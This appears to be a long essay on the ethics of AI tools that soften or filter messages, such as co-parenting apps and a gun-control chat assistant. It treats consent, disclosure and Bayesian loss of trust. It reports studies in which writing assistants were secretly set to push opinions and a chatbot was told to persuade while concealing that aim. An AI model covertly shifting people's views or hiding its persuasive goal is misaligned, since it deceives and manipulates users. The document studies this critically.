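According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks manipulation has no sharp boundary and isn't typically bad, because people constantly use small non-rational influences to ease awkwardness and misunderstanding. Much of what a rewriting tool does is of this kind. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that worries people, and ask whether it is a problem, than to agree on a definition of manipulation. For rewriting tools, that feature is what the recipient comes to believe about the speaker.

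### Why unchanged policy views don't settle the matter

Argyle and colleagues conclude that AI can improve political conversations "without manipulating participants' views", because participants' views on gun policy did not change. This is fair as a claim about gun policy, and it rules out one real danger, a tool that quietly pushes a political line.

Unchanged views on guns don't rule out manipulation in general, since on all the accounts above, someone can be manipulated about one thing while holding firm on another. The researchers set out to make partners more willing to let opponents argue their case, and they succeeded. If changing an attitude were enough to make an influence manipulative, that result would count against the assistant. If manipulation depends instead on how the influence works, unchanged views on guns still don't show that the assistant wasn't manipulative.

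Suppose an opponent of gun control receives B and concludes that the speaker respects them and would be content with some joint effort on safety. They oppose a ban as firmly as before, so a survey on gun policy would show no change. But they are wrong about what the speaker wants and thinks of them. They might then tell this apparently friendly stranger something they would never tell someone who had accused them of not caring about dead children.

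Analysis of the experiment's messages shows that this is a practical concern. The rewordings that users accepted contained more agreement, acknowledgement, positive emotion and hedging than the originals, and readers use these features to judge a writer's attitude.

Argyle and colleagues checked whether the rewordings changed the subject. They used software to sort messages into topics such as stricter gun laws, self-defence and finding common ground, and the mix of topics was nearly the same before and after rewording. This is somewhat reassuring, because if the assistant had often replaced demands with offers to cooperate, more messages should have been about finding common ground. But the check compares only the overall mix, so individual messages could have lost their demand, or their contempt, without visibly changing the totals.

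None of this shows that the partners were mistaken. Some users may have meant every polite word, and users also became more tolerant of opponents. To find out, researchers would have to ask speakers what they think of their partners, ask the partners to guess, and see whether the guesses get better or worse when an assistant is on.

### The speaker's approval, editors and moderators

Defenders of rewriting tools can reply that the speaker approved the words, that people have always had help with their writing, and that a human moderator does much the same.

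The speaker's approval matters. Argyle and colleagues say that their assistant did not impinge on human agency, because users could always send the original. A person who reads the rewrite and sends it has said it, much as someone who signs a greetings card has sent its greeting. If they don't mean it, they are deceiving the recipient, although the operator made that easier. Some people will read the gentler version and find that they prefer it. This is an innocent kind of persuasion, and the recipient learns something true about the sender.

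But the speaker can't approve on behalf of the recipient, who is the one at risk of a false belief and hasn't approved anything. The reply is also weaker when speakers approve by reflex. The experiments suggest that they often do, since users hardly ever edited the suggestions they accepted. The reply doesn't justify automatic rewriting or incoming filters, because the speaker never sees the new words.

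Editors, secretaries and tactful friends have long softened other people's letters. This is often acceptable because readers know about it. Most people assume a president doesn't write every line of a speech, and they discount its eloquence accordingly. Sunstein makes a similar point about car advertising, which needn't appeal to reason because everyone knows that the company wants to sell cars. People in a private chat in 2022 didn't expect the messages to have been rewritten. They may come to expect it, and the same rewrite would then mislead fewer of them.

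A friend who helps with an angry letter also acts on the writer's behalf. The friend asks what the writer wants to achieve and may talk them out of sending it. A rewriting tool follows the operator's instructions, and if the operator wants calm conversations, it will suggest calmer wording even to people who have good reason to be forceful.

The third reply comes from Argyle and colleagues themselves, who compare the assistant to a trained human moderator, with the advantage that it can step in before a message is sent. This is also the main difference between the assistant and a human moderator, as the practice of mediators shows.

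Mediators, who help people in a dispute reach their own settlement, routinely restate what someone has said in less hostile terms, which they call reframing. If a father says that his former wife is trying to steal his children, the mediator might say that he is worried about losing time with them. This paraphrase is as loose as many AI rewrites, but in a joint meeting the mother has also heard the original, so reframing gives her a second way to understand him without hiding what he said. She knows how angry he is and that the calmer words are the mediator's, and the father can object that he did mean theft.

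A mediator who carries messages between two separate rooms is closer to an automatic tool, because each party hears only what the mediator passes on. The parties at least know that someone is carrying their messages. Even so, mediators have argued about the ethics of their methods for decades. In *Mediation's Dirty Little Secret* (2000), the law professor James Coben argued that manipulation and deception are common in mediation and that the profession should admit it. Comparing a tool to a human mediator therefore doesn't excuse the tool, since the mediator's methods may also be manipulative.

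Interpreters in United States federal courts work under a much stricter rule. Their standards require them to interpret completely and accurately, without altering, omitting or adding anything. An interpreter who turned a witness's insult into a polite complaint would break that rule, even if it calmed the courtroom. The judge and jury have to assess the witness, and the interpreter's version is their only access to what the witness said.

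Mediators can paraphrase freely when everyone has heard the original and can correct them. Court interpreters must be exact because the judge and jury depend on them entirely. A recipient who sees only the rewrite is just as dependent on the tool, yet most softening tools paraphrase as freely as a mediator would.

### A test with two verdicts

The following questions turn these accounts and comparisons into a short test. Two concern the speaker:

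1. Did the speaker choose this wording, after reading it and with an easy way to send the original?
2. Does the speaker know what the recipient read?

If the speaker didn't choose the wording, the operator has overridden them. That is wrong in itself, but it doesn't manipulate the speaker, because nobody has influenced their judgement. It becomes manipulation if the speaker doesn't know what the recipient read, because the speaker then decides what to say next based on a false belief that the operator could have corrected.

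Three questions concern the recipient:

3. Does the rewrite give the recipient a false belief about the speaker's claim, side, strength, demand or attitude, of a kind that could affect what the recipient does?
4. Could the recipient easily find out?
5. Would the operator still use the rewrite if it calmed the recipient but hid what the speaker wants?

A rewrite is manipulation on most of the accounts if it gives the recipient a false belief that matters and that they can't easily discover. If it creates no false belief, it is usually help. The last question is about the whole tool. An operator who would have to answer yes to it may be producing harmless rewrites today, but has no reason to keep them harmless.

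The table applies the test to the example message, assuming that the speaker really feels the contempt in the original and that nobody tells the recipient about a rewrite made before sending. It also assumes that the automatic tool doesn't show the speaker its rewrite, and that the recipient switched on the incoming filter but cannot see the originals.

| Design and rewrite | Verdict for the speaker | Verdict for the recipient | Where the accounts disagree |
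|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing assistant, A | Helped | Helped: the blame and the demand are plain | Susser and colleagues could object that the tool is hidden |
| Rephrasing assistant, B | Helped, if they read it properly | Manipulated by the speaker, with the tool's help | Noggle would clear an operator who thinks the speaker means it |
| Automatic rewriting, A | Overridden, and misled about what went out | Slightly misled: credits the speaker with restraint | Noggle could call it counselling; Susser and colleagues could call it manipulation |
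| Automatic rewriting, B | Overridden, and badly misled | Manipulated | Little, though Sunstein might hesitate if the only aim is a better mood |
| Incoming filter, A | Misled about what the recipient read | Helped: they asked for softer words | Klenk would ask why the operator softens messages |
| Incoming filter, B | Misled, and in effect unheard | Misled about the side and the demand | The influence isn't hidden, but the belief is false |

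The accounts differ most over A when a tool sends it automatically. The recipient's only mistake is to suppose that an angry person chose to be civil. That could seriously mislead a separated parent who is trying to judge whether the other parent has calmed down. The mistake is smaller with a rephrasing assistant, because a speaker who picks A over the original has shown some restraint.

The last row is also difficult because a person who turns on a filter has agreed to softer words, and Sunstein argues that consent can justify manipulation. But wanting fewer insults doesn't mean agreeing to be told that an opponent is an ally. Sunstein also argues that openness without consent does not justify manipulation. B shows why, since a notice that the filter had changed the message would still leave the recipient unaware of the demand.

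The verdicts depend on the circumstances as well as the design. If the speaker cools down, reads B and means it, the second row counts as helping both people. If the recipient can open the original with one tap, they can correct a false impression, although many people will never open it.

### What AI developers and the law forbid

Developers' rules on manipulation mostly protect the person who is talking to the model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its model Claude should behave. Under it, Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. The constitution also includes a test: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test resembles Sunstein's remark that people feel used when they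 learn the full story. An operator could also apply it to the recipients of rewritten messages.

However, the constitution's honesty rules concern what Claude asserts in its own name, and when Claude drafts B for a speaker, the speaker asserts it. Whether Claude should help then depends mainly on how much B might harm someone else, and a little false warmth in an argument about guns would rarely count as serious harm.

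OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, has the same focus. Its 2025 versions forbid the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. The user is the speaker if the assistant rephrases outgoing messages, and the recipient if it filters incoming ones. In each case the other person gets much weaker protection, so an operator can't rely on the model's own rules to protect both.

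The European Union's AI Act sets a far higher threshold. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under three conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

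Automatic rewriting with B could meet the first of these conditions, since the recipient relies on words the speaker never chose. But a more pleasant chat about gun laws seldom leads to any particular decision, let alone a harmful one. So most rewrites that fail the two-party test would be legal under this article.

*The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but that a legal right risks being too vague and too broad, so lawmakers should begin with the most egregious practices. An operator should therefore not treat the legal threshold as a standard for good design.

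Softening can reach that threshold when the recipient needs to know that the sender is hostile. Suppose an incoming filter turned a former partner's threat into a mild complaint, and the recipient, reassured, agreed to meet them alone. By removing the warning, the tool would have caused the recipient to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, with a serious risk of harm.

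## Getting the speaker's consent

A speaker who turns on a rewriting tool has usually agreed to less than the operator assumes. Consent covers four separate things: having the tool on, each change it makes, the operator's goal, and the storage or study of drafts. A person can reasonably accept some and refuse others. For example, many people would welcome help with their tone but would not want a company to keep an insult they typed and then deleted.

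### What the speaker agrees to

Consent to turning the tool on is the easiest kind to get. The speaker needs to know when the tool steps in, which messages it covers, whether it can change anything without asking, and how to turn it off, all of which fits on one screen. But people forget what they have turned on, and a parent who wanted help during a bitter divorce may not want it two years later, so the operator should ask again from time to time.

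This agreement also means little if the speaker had no choice. University of East Anglia's *Co-parenting Apps* notes that some local judges order separated parents to communicate through an app. In Mediate This!'s podcast episode *Sol Kennedy on Using AI to Reduce Co-Parenting Conflict*, the mediator Matthew Brickman reports that most judges in Florida do the same. A parent under such an order uses the app because the court requires it, so they need to be able to turn the rewriting on or off separately. Australian National University's *Post-Separation Parenting App Information*, a guide based on a two-year study, recommends that users be able to do this for each feature. It also recommends that court orders include an expiry date, so that parents don't have to keep using an app that isn't helping.

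Asking speakers to approve each change takes the most time, because for every message they have to compare two versions and notice what the rewrite adds or drops. An operator can reduce this time by asking only about changes of substance. Hardly anyone needs to approve a corrected spelling, but speakers should approve any change to what they claim or demand. The tool then has to detect such changes, which is harder than detecting angry words.

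Speakers rarely hear about the operator's goal, although it shapes every suggestion they see. The operator can explain it in one sentence, such as "This tool suggests wording that makes the other person more likely to reply." Explaining the goal mainly hurts operators whose goal users would dislike, such as keeping them on the platform longer.

Some apps let the speaker choose among goals for the rewrite. TalkingParents' *How to use Writing Assist?* describes two styles: "Grey Rock", which is short, factual and unemotional, and "Yellow Rock", which is also unemotional but more polite. Its competitor OurFamilyWizard offers considerate, casual, neutral, direct and professional tones. Speakers can learn something from such a menu about what the operator thinks a good message should include and leave out. None of the seven styles is meant for a parent who wants the other parent to know how angry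 they are, although "direct" comes closest.

Drafts need separate permission because they contain things people decide not to say. The speaker should know whether a draft leaves their phone, who can read it, how long the operator keeps it, and whether anyone will use it for research or to train a model. Many people will refuse, so the operator will lose some data, including rejected rewrites that a developer would like to study.

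But a tool can work without keeping drafts, as WhatsApp's design suggests. OurFamilyWizard's *Tonemeter & Writing Assistant* promises that the company processes messages on its own infrastructure, sends none to outside AI providers and saves no drafts. *Considerations for Judges and Supervised Visitation Providers*, a guide to keeping abuse survivors safe when they use these apps, warns about consent prompts that have "Yes" ticked in advance and don't mention that the company will share the data. It also points out that nobody can steal or share data that a company never collected.

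### Why a click on "accept" is weak evidence

A speaker who types the example message, sees rewrite B and accepts it may have cooled down and decided that they prefer it. They may also have been in a hurry, or assumed that the software is better than they are at polite wording. The click shows only that they would rather send B at that moment than write something else.

These companies sell their tools largely on convenience. OurFamilyWizard advertises "calmer co-parenting messages, faster". TalkingParents suggests that parents scan a draft for sentiment, rewrite it with the assistant, and scan it again to see whether it has improved. Refusing a rewrite can feel like failing when the tool has just graded the message and offered to raise the grade. OurFamilyWizard's *ToneMeter AI* also promotes the tool as a way to keep a clean record "in case you head back to court". A parent who expects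 a judge to read their messages has good reason to accept anything that sounds calm, whether or not they mean it.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) studied how much convenience matters. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. For one group, the researchers had secretly instructed it to argue that social media is good, and for the other, that it is bad. Independent judges classified each sentence, and the researchers scored the posts from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good).

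Each assistant moved the average post about 0.29 points towards its own side, compared with posts by people who wrote alone. That is half the standard deviation of 0.58, a measure of how much the posts varied. The shift was 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience explains some but not all of the effect. Comparing fast and slow writers may exaggerate the role of haste, because accepting ready-made sentences saves time.

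Most participants did not accept suggestions blindly. They wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the model. The assistant still affected their answers in a survey afterwards. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the opposite direction. Few people noticed the slant. Even among participants whose opinions the model contradicted, more than half found its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

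Several of the same researchers then tested whether warnings protect people. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 2,582 people and published the results in *Science Advances* in March as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

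In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. Others read a list of the model's arguments before writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone can't explain the result. According to Dolan, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted no suggestions.

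In the second experiment, 1,097 participants, whose opinions the researchers had measured weeks earlier, wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some received suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic, and their attitudes again moved towards the model's position, while those of people who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

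Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause. People may change their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The model's arguments may also come to mind most easily afterwards. The researchers measured only short-term effects.

These findings weaken the case for relying on the speaker's right to refuse. If reading a suggested rewrite can change a speaker's mind, refusing it comes too late, so a tool should show one only when the speaker asks. The tool must still tell speakers the operator's goal because they are entitled to know it, but knowing the goal may not stop it from influencing them.

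The researchers built their assistants to favour a side, which is an important limit on the comparison with calming tools. Jakesch and colleagues inserted a hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence because GPT-3 otherwise tended to go along with writers who argued strongly for the opposite view. A rephrasing assistant starts from the speaker's own draft and does not have to take sides. The gun-control assistant did not change its users' views on policy.

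However, a calming tool favours a certain way of treating opponents, and users of the gun-control assistant became somewhat more tolerant of theirs. Perhaps someone who often sends messages like B would also come to prefer a talk about gun safety to a ban. This is speculation, but an operator could check by asking users what they want, both before they start using the tool and some months later.

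### Apps for separated parents

Consent is hardest to get right between separated parents, who often have to keep writing to each other and may later have to show their messages to a judge. Apps for separated parents usually combine messaging with a shared calendar and a record of expenses. The Australian National University guide had no data on whether such apps work. It relied on divorce mediators who tried out nine of them in role plays, and many became less enthusiastic afterward.

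OurFamilyWizard and TalkingParents offer rephrasing assistants. OurFamilyWizard's *How do I use Writing Assistant?* explains that the app marks tense phrases in red while a parent types. The parent can then open a suggested rewrite, switch between it and the original, edit it or ask for another. The draft changes only when the parent chooses "Apply to Draft", and the message isn't sent until they press "Send". TalkingParents also lets the parent switch between versions and send either one.

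These designs handle consent to each change fairly well. OurFamilyWizard's assurance that the tool "doesn't change your meaning" is harder to accept, because a calmer message expresses a different attitude, and attitude is part of what the speaker means.

The co-parenting app BestInterest suggests improvements to its user's outgoing messages, but it also filters what the other parent sends. Its founder, Sol Kennedy, explains the filter in *How The Best Interest CoParenting App Can Give You Peace*, an interview with divorce coach Karen Covy. By default, the app rewrites incoming messages in what the company calls "mediator voice". In his example, a father tells the mother that because she is always late, he is reminding her to collect the children from soccer at three. The mother reads only that he would like her to collect them at three.

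The father may not know this is happening. In BestInterest's solo mode, the user gives the other parent a new phone number, and the app filters every text sent to it. The user's replies look like ordinary texts. Kennedy told Covy that unless the user tells the other parent, "They'll never know." He said on Mediate This! that about 60 per cent of users are in solo mode. If that figure is right, most users are filtering messages from someone who hasn't agreed to any of the four things.

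The case for letting them do so is strong. Nobody has a duty to read abuse, and blocking the sender's number would make it harder to arrange the children's care. Before the app existed, Kennedy paid a former co-worker to read his incoming messages for him, and few people would say he needed the sender's permission. Requiring permission would also give a veto to the person sending the harmful messages. Kennedy says solo mode is especially helpful in cases of domestic abuse, where even asking could put the recipient at risk.

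Speakers have to accept that people may ignore them. But a parent who wrongly believes the other parent has read the whole message has no reason to phone, contact a lawyer or try again more politely, as they could if they knew they had been ignored. The filter also removes more than abuse. Kennedy aims to keep messages focused on the children, and he treats "always late" as mere provocation, but a parent who really is always late for pickups may need to hear it.

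Covy also pointed out that a user can limit notifications to one an hour or one a day, and that the other parent, getting no answer, might send more messages and grow angrier. Kennedy agreed that this could happen but thought the other parent would eventually get used to waiting.

On balance, recipients should not need the speaker's permission to hide, delay or summarise a message, because each of us may decide what we read. But that does not entitle them to attribute new words to the speaker. Mediator voice stays within this limit, since a sentence beginning "Sol would like" is plainly a report. In an earlier podcast, VanValkenburg and Gore's *Interview with Sol Kennedy, Founder of the Best Interest Parenting App*, Kennedy gave an example that exceeds it. A message that called the recipient a jerk and ended with a threat became "please pick them up at eight", though the speaker never said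 "please".

The recipient also can't give a company permission to study the speaker's messages. Kennedy said on Mediate This! that the app learns over time from what the two parents send each other. In solo mode, one of those parents has never seen a privacy notice.

### What happens to the originals

The apps keep different things, and the one that acts without the speaker's consent keeps the most of what the speaker wrote.

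| Tool | Whose words it changes | Who decides | What the app keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OurFamilyWizard, Writing Assistant | The user's drafts | The user, each time | The sent version only |
| BestInterest, outgoing review | The user's drafts | The user, each time | The sent version only |
| BestInterest, incoming filter | The other parent's messages | The recipient, in the settings | The full original, which the recipient can open and show to a court |

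The Australian National University guide notes that judges tend to prefer parents' raw communication. BestInterest's filter lets a judge read exactly what the other parent sent, but when a parent uses a rephrasing assistant, the hostile draft never becomes part of the record. OurFamilyWizard also keeps no log of whether a parent used its rephrasing tool.

This worries some recipients. In *How to Benefit When Your Co-Parent Uses AI to Communicate*, an article for TalkingParents, family therapist Andrews quotes a typical fear: "Now the court won't see what I'm really dealing with." Andrews advises parents to watch whether the other parent's behaviour matches the messages. For example, a parent might politely support an after-school activity but still block the enrolment.

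Research on family violence gives some support to this fear. Irving (2024), in *Post-Separation Parenting Apps in the Context of Family Violence*, studied 33 mothers who had experienced controlling, abusive or violent behaviour through parenting apps. For 24, the apps did more good than harm, largely by deterring abuse or recording it. For the other nine, they did more harm than good, mainly through the other parent's manipulation and false narratives. The sample is small, app companies helped to recruit it, and the study concerns parenting apps in general. Still, a rephrasing assistant would be useful to a parent who is building a false picture of themselves for the court.

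That doesn't justify saving every draft. People haven't said something to anyone if they thought better of it before sending, and they would stop using the tool if a former partner's lawyer could read what they had deleted. It would be better for courts to give less weight to tone, now that a calm message is so easy to produce.

Keeping the original message helps less with threats if nobody opens it in time. Kennedy suggests that users wait to read the full message until they are with a friend or therapist. This is sensible for insults, but in two of his interviews the text the app removes includes "or else". The app indicates that there is more to the message, but he describes the same notice for insults and threats. He told Karen Covy that anything urgent gets through at once, but didn't say whether a vague threat counts as urgent. "Or else" may mean a letter from a lawyer or a visit at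 night, and the sender's former partner is more likely than a model to interpret it correctly.

Courts would also need to know what the recipient saw. If a judge reads a page of threats followed by the reply "OK", the recipient may seem unconcerned even though they had read only a polite summary. An incoming filter should therefore keep both the original and the version it displayed, and record when the recipient opened each.

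### What the screen should show

Small decisions in the screen's design affect whether a speaker really chooses what to send. The most important is which version goes out if the speaker only presses "Send". It should be the original, as with OurFamilyWizard, so that a tired or hurried speaker at least sends their own words.

An operator can test how much its layout affects which version people send by putting the rewrite in the message box for a random half of volunteers and the original for the rest. If far more people send the rewrite when it is already in the box, many of them are accepting the default without choosing the words.

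Highlighting helps if it marks the right text. OurFamilyWizard highlights phrases in the draft that might cause trouble, which encourages the speaker to change them. The speaker also needs to see what the rewrite removes or adds. For B, a line above the suggestion could read, "This version no longer asks for a ban and adds a compliment." Someone who wanted a ban is unlikely to overlook that line, but could easily skip coloured words in two similar paragraphs.

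The tool should also give a reason that the speaker can check. TalkingParents' *How to use Sentiment Scanner?* describes a scan that labels a message positive, neutral or negative, which leaves the speaker to guess the problem. BestInterest can point out that a proposed pickup time conflicts with the parenting plan, the agreed schedule for the children's care. A parent can check the plan and decide the app is wrong. Reasons take time to read, so a tool should limit them to a sentence and omit them for trivial changes.

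Refusing a rewrite should take one step and no more effort than accepting it. Describing BestInterest's review of outgoing messages, Kennedy told VanValkenburg and Gore that if a user gets carried away, "we'll make sure to stop it before it goes out", but he later assured Covy that the app would always leave the decision to the user. Speakers need to know whether the app can block a message before they rely on it in an argument.

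Refusing should also carry no penalty. OurFamilyWizard doesn't log use of its assistant, so neither a judge nor the other parent can learn that someone saw a gentler version and sent the harsh one. They also can't learn whether the assistant helped write a calm message. Parents wouldn't be free to refuse suggestions if a court could see the full drafting history, and a tool that people are meant to use honestly should protect that freedom even though the court then knows less.

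### A consent procedure for each design

For a rephrasing assistant, the operator can ask for every kind of consent directly:

1. Leave the tool off until the speaker turns it on. The screen for doing so should state the operator's goal and show a sample message with its rewrite.
2. Ask about storing or studying drafts in a separate question, with the answer set to "no" and the tool fully usable either way.
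3. Show a rewrite only when the speaker requests one. The tool may mark a phrase in the draft first.
4. Keep the original in the message box, and describe in words any change to the claim, side, strength, demand or attitude.
5. Let the speaker send the original with one tap, without a second warning or any record that others can see.
6. Ask after a few months whether the speaker still wants the tool. The operator can also show volunteers a few of their sent messages the next day and ask whether they stand by the wording.

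Automatic rewriting can't meet this standard, because nobody can approve words they haven't seen. Speakers can only agree in advance to narrow, predictable changes. "Remove swear words" is clear enough to agree to, but "make my messages more constructive" could produce more than one kind of rewrite. The operator should show the speaker the new text immediately and allow a few seconds to cancel it before it is sent. Even a short delay is a nuisance in a fast game, so speakers should be able to turn off the delay when the only change is removing swear words.

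If a rewrite would change the speaker's claim, side or demand, the tool should ask them before sending it, as a rephrasing assistant does. If the platform's rules forbid the original, the speaker can't insist on sending it, but they should be able to withdraw the message rather than have the platform send a rewrite. The tool should ask separately for permission to store drafts.

The recipient decides whether to use an incoming filter, and the speaker's rights limit what it may do. The speaker should normally get a short notice that their messages may arrive as summaries, and a way to mark something as urgent. The recipient should be able to turn this notice off if it would put them in danger, without having to prove the danger to the operator. The operator should process the speaker's messages only to run the filter and should not train a model on them unless the speaker agrees.

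The filter should report what the speaker wrote and never compose a message in the speaker's name. It might turn the example message into "The sender wants guns banned and accuses you of caring more about guns than about children's deaths", or give only the demand and say that it has hidden an accusation. A possible threat needs its own warning and a direct link to the original, even if this sometimes causes a false alarm.

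## Telling the recipient

A recipient who doesn't know that a tool has softened a message tends to trust the speaker too much. A notice can correct this, but it may also make the recipient think worse of the speaker and the operator, which gives operators a reason to say nothing. Since August 2026, European Union law has required invisible marks on many AI-rewritten texts, but it seldom gives the recipient of a private message a right to a visible notice. Operators therefore have to decide for themselves what to disclose, and the right choice depends on who picked the wording and what the recipient might do because of it.

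### What the recipient loses

People read politeness as evidence of respect, and a rewriting tool weakens that evidence. An invented example shows by how much. Suppose half the people arguing about guns on a platform respect their opponents and half are hostile to them. Without a tool, respectful people write politely 80 per cent of the time and hostile people 20 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that the writer of a polite message is respectful:

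> (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The operator then introduces a tool that turns two in three rude drafts polite, whoever wrote them. Respectful people's messages are now polite 93 per cent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 2/3) and hostile people's 73 per cent of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 2/3), so the chance falls:

> (0.5 × 0.933) ÷ (0.5 × 0.933 + 0.5 × 0.733) = 0.56

A polite message is now only a little better than a coin toss as a guide to the writer's attitude. A recipient who has never heard of the tool still believes 80 per cent. The same example with 300 messages, half from each kind of writer, looks like this:

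| Message | From respectful people | From hostile people | Chance that the writer is respectful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite draft, sent as written | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| Rude draft, softened by the tool | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Rude draft, sent as written | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| All polite messages | 140 | 110 | 56% |

A recipient who doesn't know about the rewriting would expect 50 of the 250 polite messages to come from hostile people, but 110 do. Rude messages are as informative as before, but recipients see only a third as many.

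The tool also disadvantages respectful people who write politely without help. Once recipients learn that it exists, they cannot tell these people's messages from softened ones, and their trust in both falls to 56 per cent.

The example assumes that the tool softens everyone's rude drafts at the same rate. With a rephrasing assistant, respectful people might accept its suggestions more often than hostile people. If respectful people accepted nine in ten and hostile people accepted half, 27 softened messages would come from respectful people and 60 from hostile ones. The chance that the writer of a softened message is respectful would then rise from 20 to 31 per cent. Automatic rewriting removes this small clue because writers don't choose whether their drafts are softened.

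The partners in the gun-control experiment weren't told that an AI had reworded messages they received, though few of them would have faced much hostility without the tool. The false belief does more harm when someone acts on it. For example, a tenant who takes a landlord's softened message as a sign of good faith might put off getting legal advice until it is too late.

### What disclosure costs

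*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised experiments in which pairs of people chatted with or without smart replies, the short ready-made answers that messaging apps offer. Smart replies made conversations faster and more positive, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using smart replies rated that partner worse.

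The researchers randomly assigned the smart replies but not people's suspicions that a partner was using AI. Some people may have been suspicious because they already disliked their partner, so the experiments can't show how much suspicion alone lowers someone's opinion of a partner.

A more recent experiment did randomly assign whether people were told that AI was involved, though in a different setting. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom in February and March 2026. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk with them. The researchers varied whether the contact would come from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether its aim would be to inform or to persuade.

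The table shows how each feature changed people's reactions, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reaction | AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Wish to avoid future contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
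| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |
| Willingness to take part | No significant change | No significant change / −0.23 |

People objected to persuasion mostly because they felt it threatened their freedom, and to AI mostly because they considered it an improper way to campaign. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the combination to be worse than the two penalties added together, but they found no sign of this, and in the UK the penalties partly overlapped. In both countries, the people who considered AI riskiest were the most willing to avoid the campaign in future and to think badly of the organisation behind it.

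The same researchers had reported in 2025 that people were less willing to join a democratic discussion when AI rather than a human would facilitate it, and expected the discussion to be of lower quality.

These results concern AI that replaces a person, whereas a rewriting tool helps one. Recipients might mind that less because a human still wrote to them, or more because the words come from someone they know. Participants also judged only a description, with no conversation to weigh against it. The penalty on the organisation is still a warning for operators, because a company that discloses its tool may face that penalty while a competitor that says nothing avoids it.

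### When the benefit depends on silence

Suppose an operator finds that softened messages make recipients feel understood, but only until they learn about the tool. The benefit seems never to have been legitimate, because it depended on recipients believing that the kind words were the speaker's own. In the invented example, the difference between 80 and 56 per cent is unearned trust. An operator that keeps quiet about the tool to preserve that trust is benefiting from a mistake it could correct.

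But disclosure can also destroy a real benefit. Someone who writes bluntly in a second language might use a tool to express the respect they actually feel. If the recipient dislikes AI and dismisses the message because of the notice, the recipient ends up with a less accurate picture of the speaker than before the notice. Some benefits also don't depend on what the recipient believes about the speaker. A recipient of rewrite A may follow the argument better because fewer insults distract from it, and learning about the tool doesn't make the argument worse.

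Whether the benefit was legitimate therefore depends on why it vanishes. An operator could investigate this by asking volunteers to let some recipients see their original drafts. If recipients think much less of a speaker after reading the original, the rewrite misled them. If the original makes little difference but being told about the AI does, they are reacting to the technology.

Even then, not telling the recipient is a poor remedy. Recipients may have reasons for disliking AI in personal messages that the operator doesn't share, and their relationship with the speaker is at stake. Silence also works only while people are unaware of such tools. As the tools become well known, recipients will start to discount every polite message, including those from people who never used one. A notice explaining what the tool changed at least lets recipients discount only the messages it altered.

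### Naming the tool's goal

A notice can mention that AI was involved, or it can also explain what the AI was trying to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared the two in late July 2026. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. The chatbot had instructions to win people over with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. It behaved the same way with everyone, and only the disclosure differed:

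- **No disclosure.** Participants saw a plain chat window.
- **AI label.** Before the chat, a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge explained that the partner was a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout.
- **AI label and intent.** The card added that the chatbot had instructions to change the participant's opinion and to conceal this. It named the position the chatbot would defend and quoted the instructions themselves.

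On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with both the label and the intent disclosed. The label made no meaningful difference, although 97.8 per cent of those who saw it remembered it. This is probably because it gave them no new information, since at least 98 per cent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

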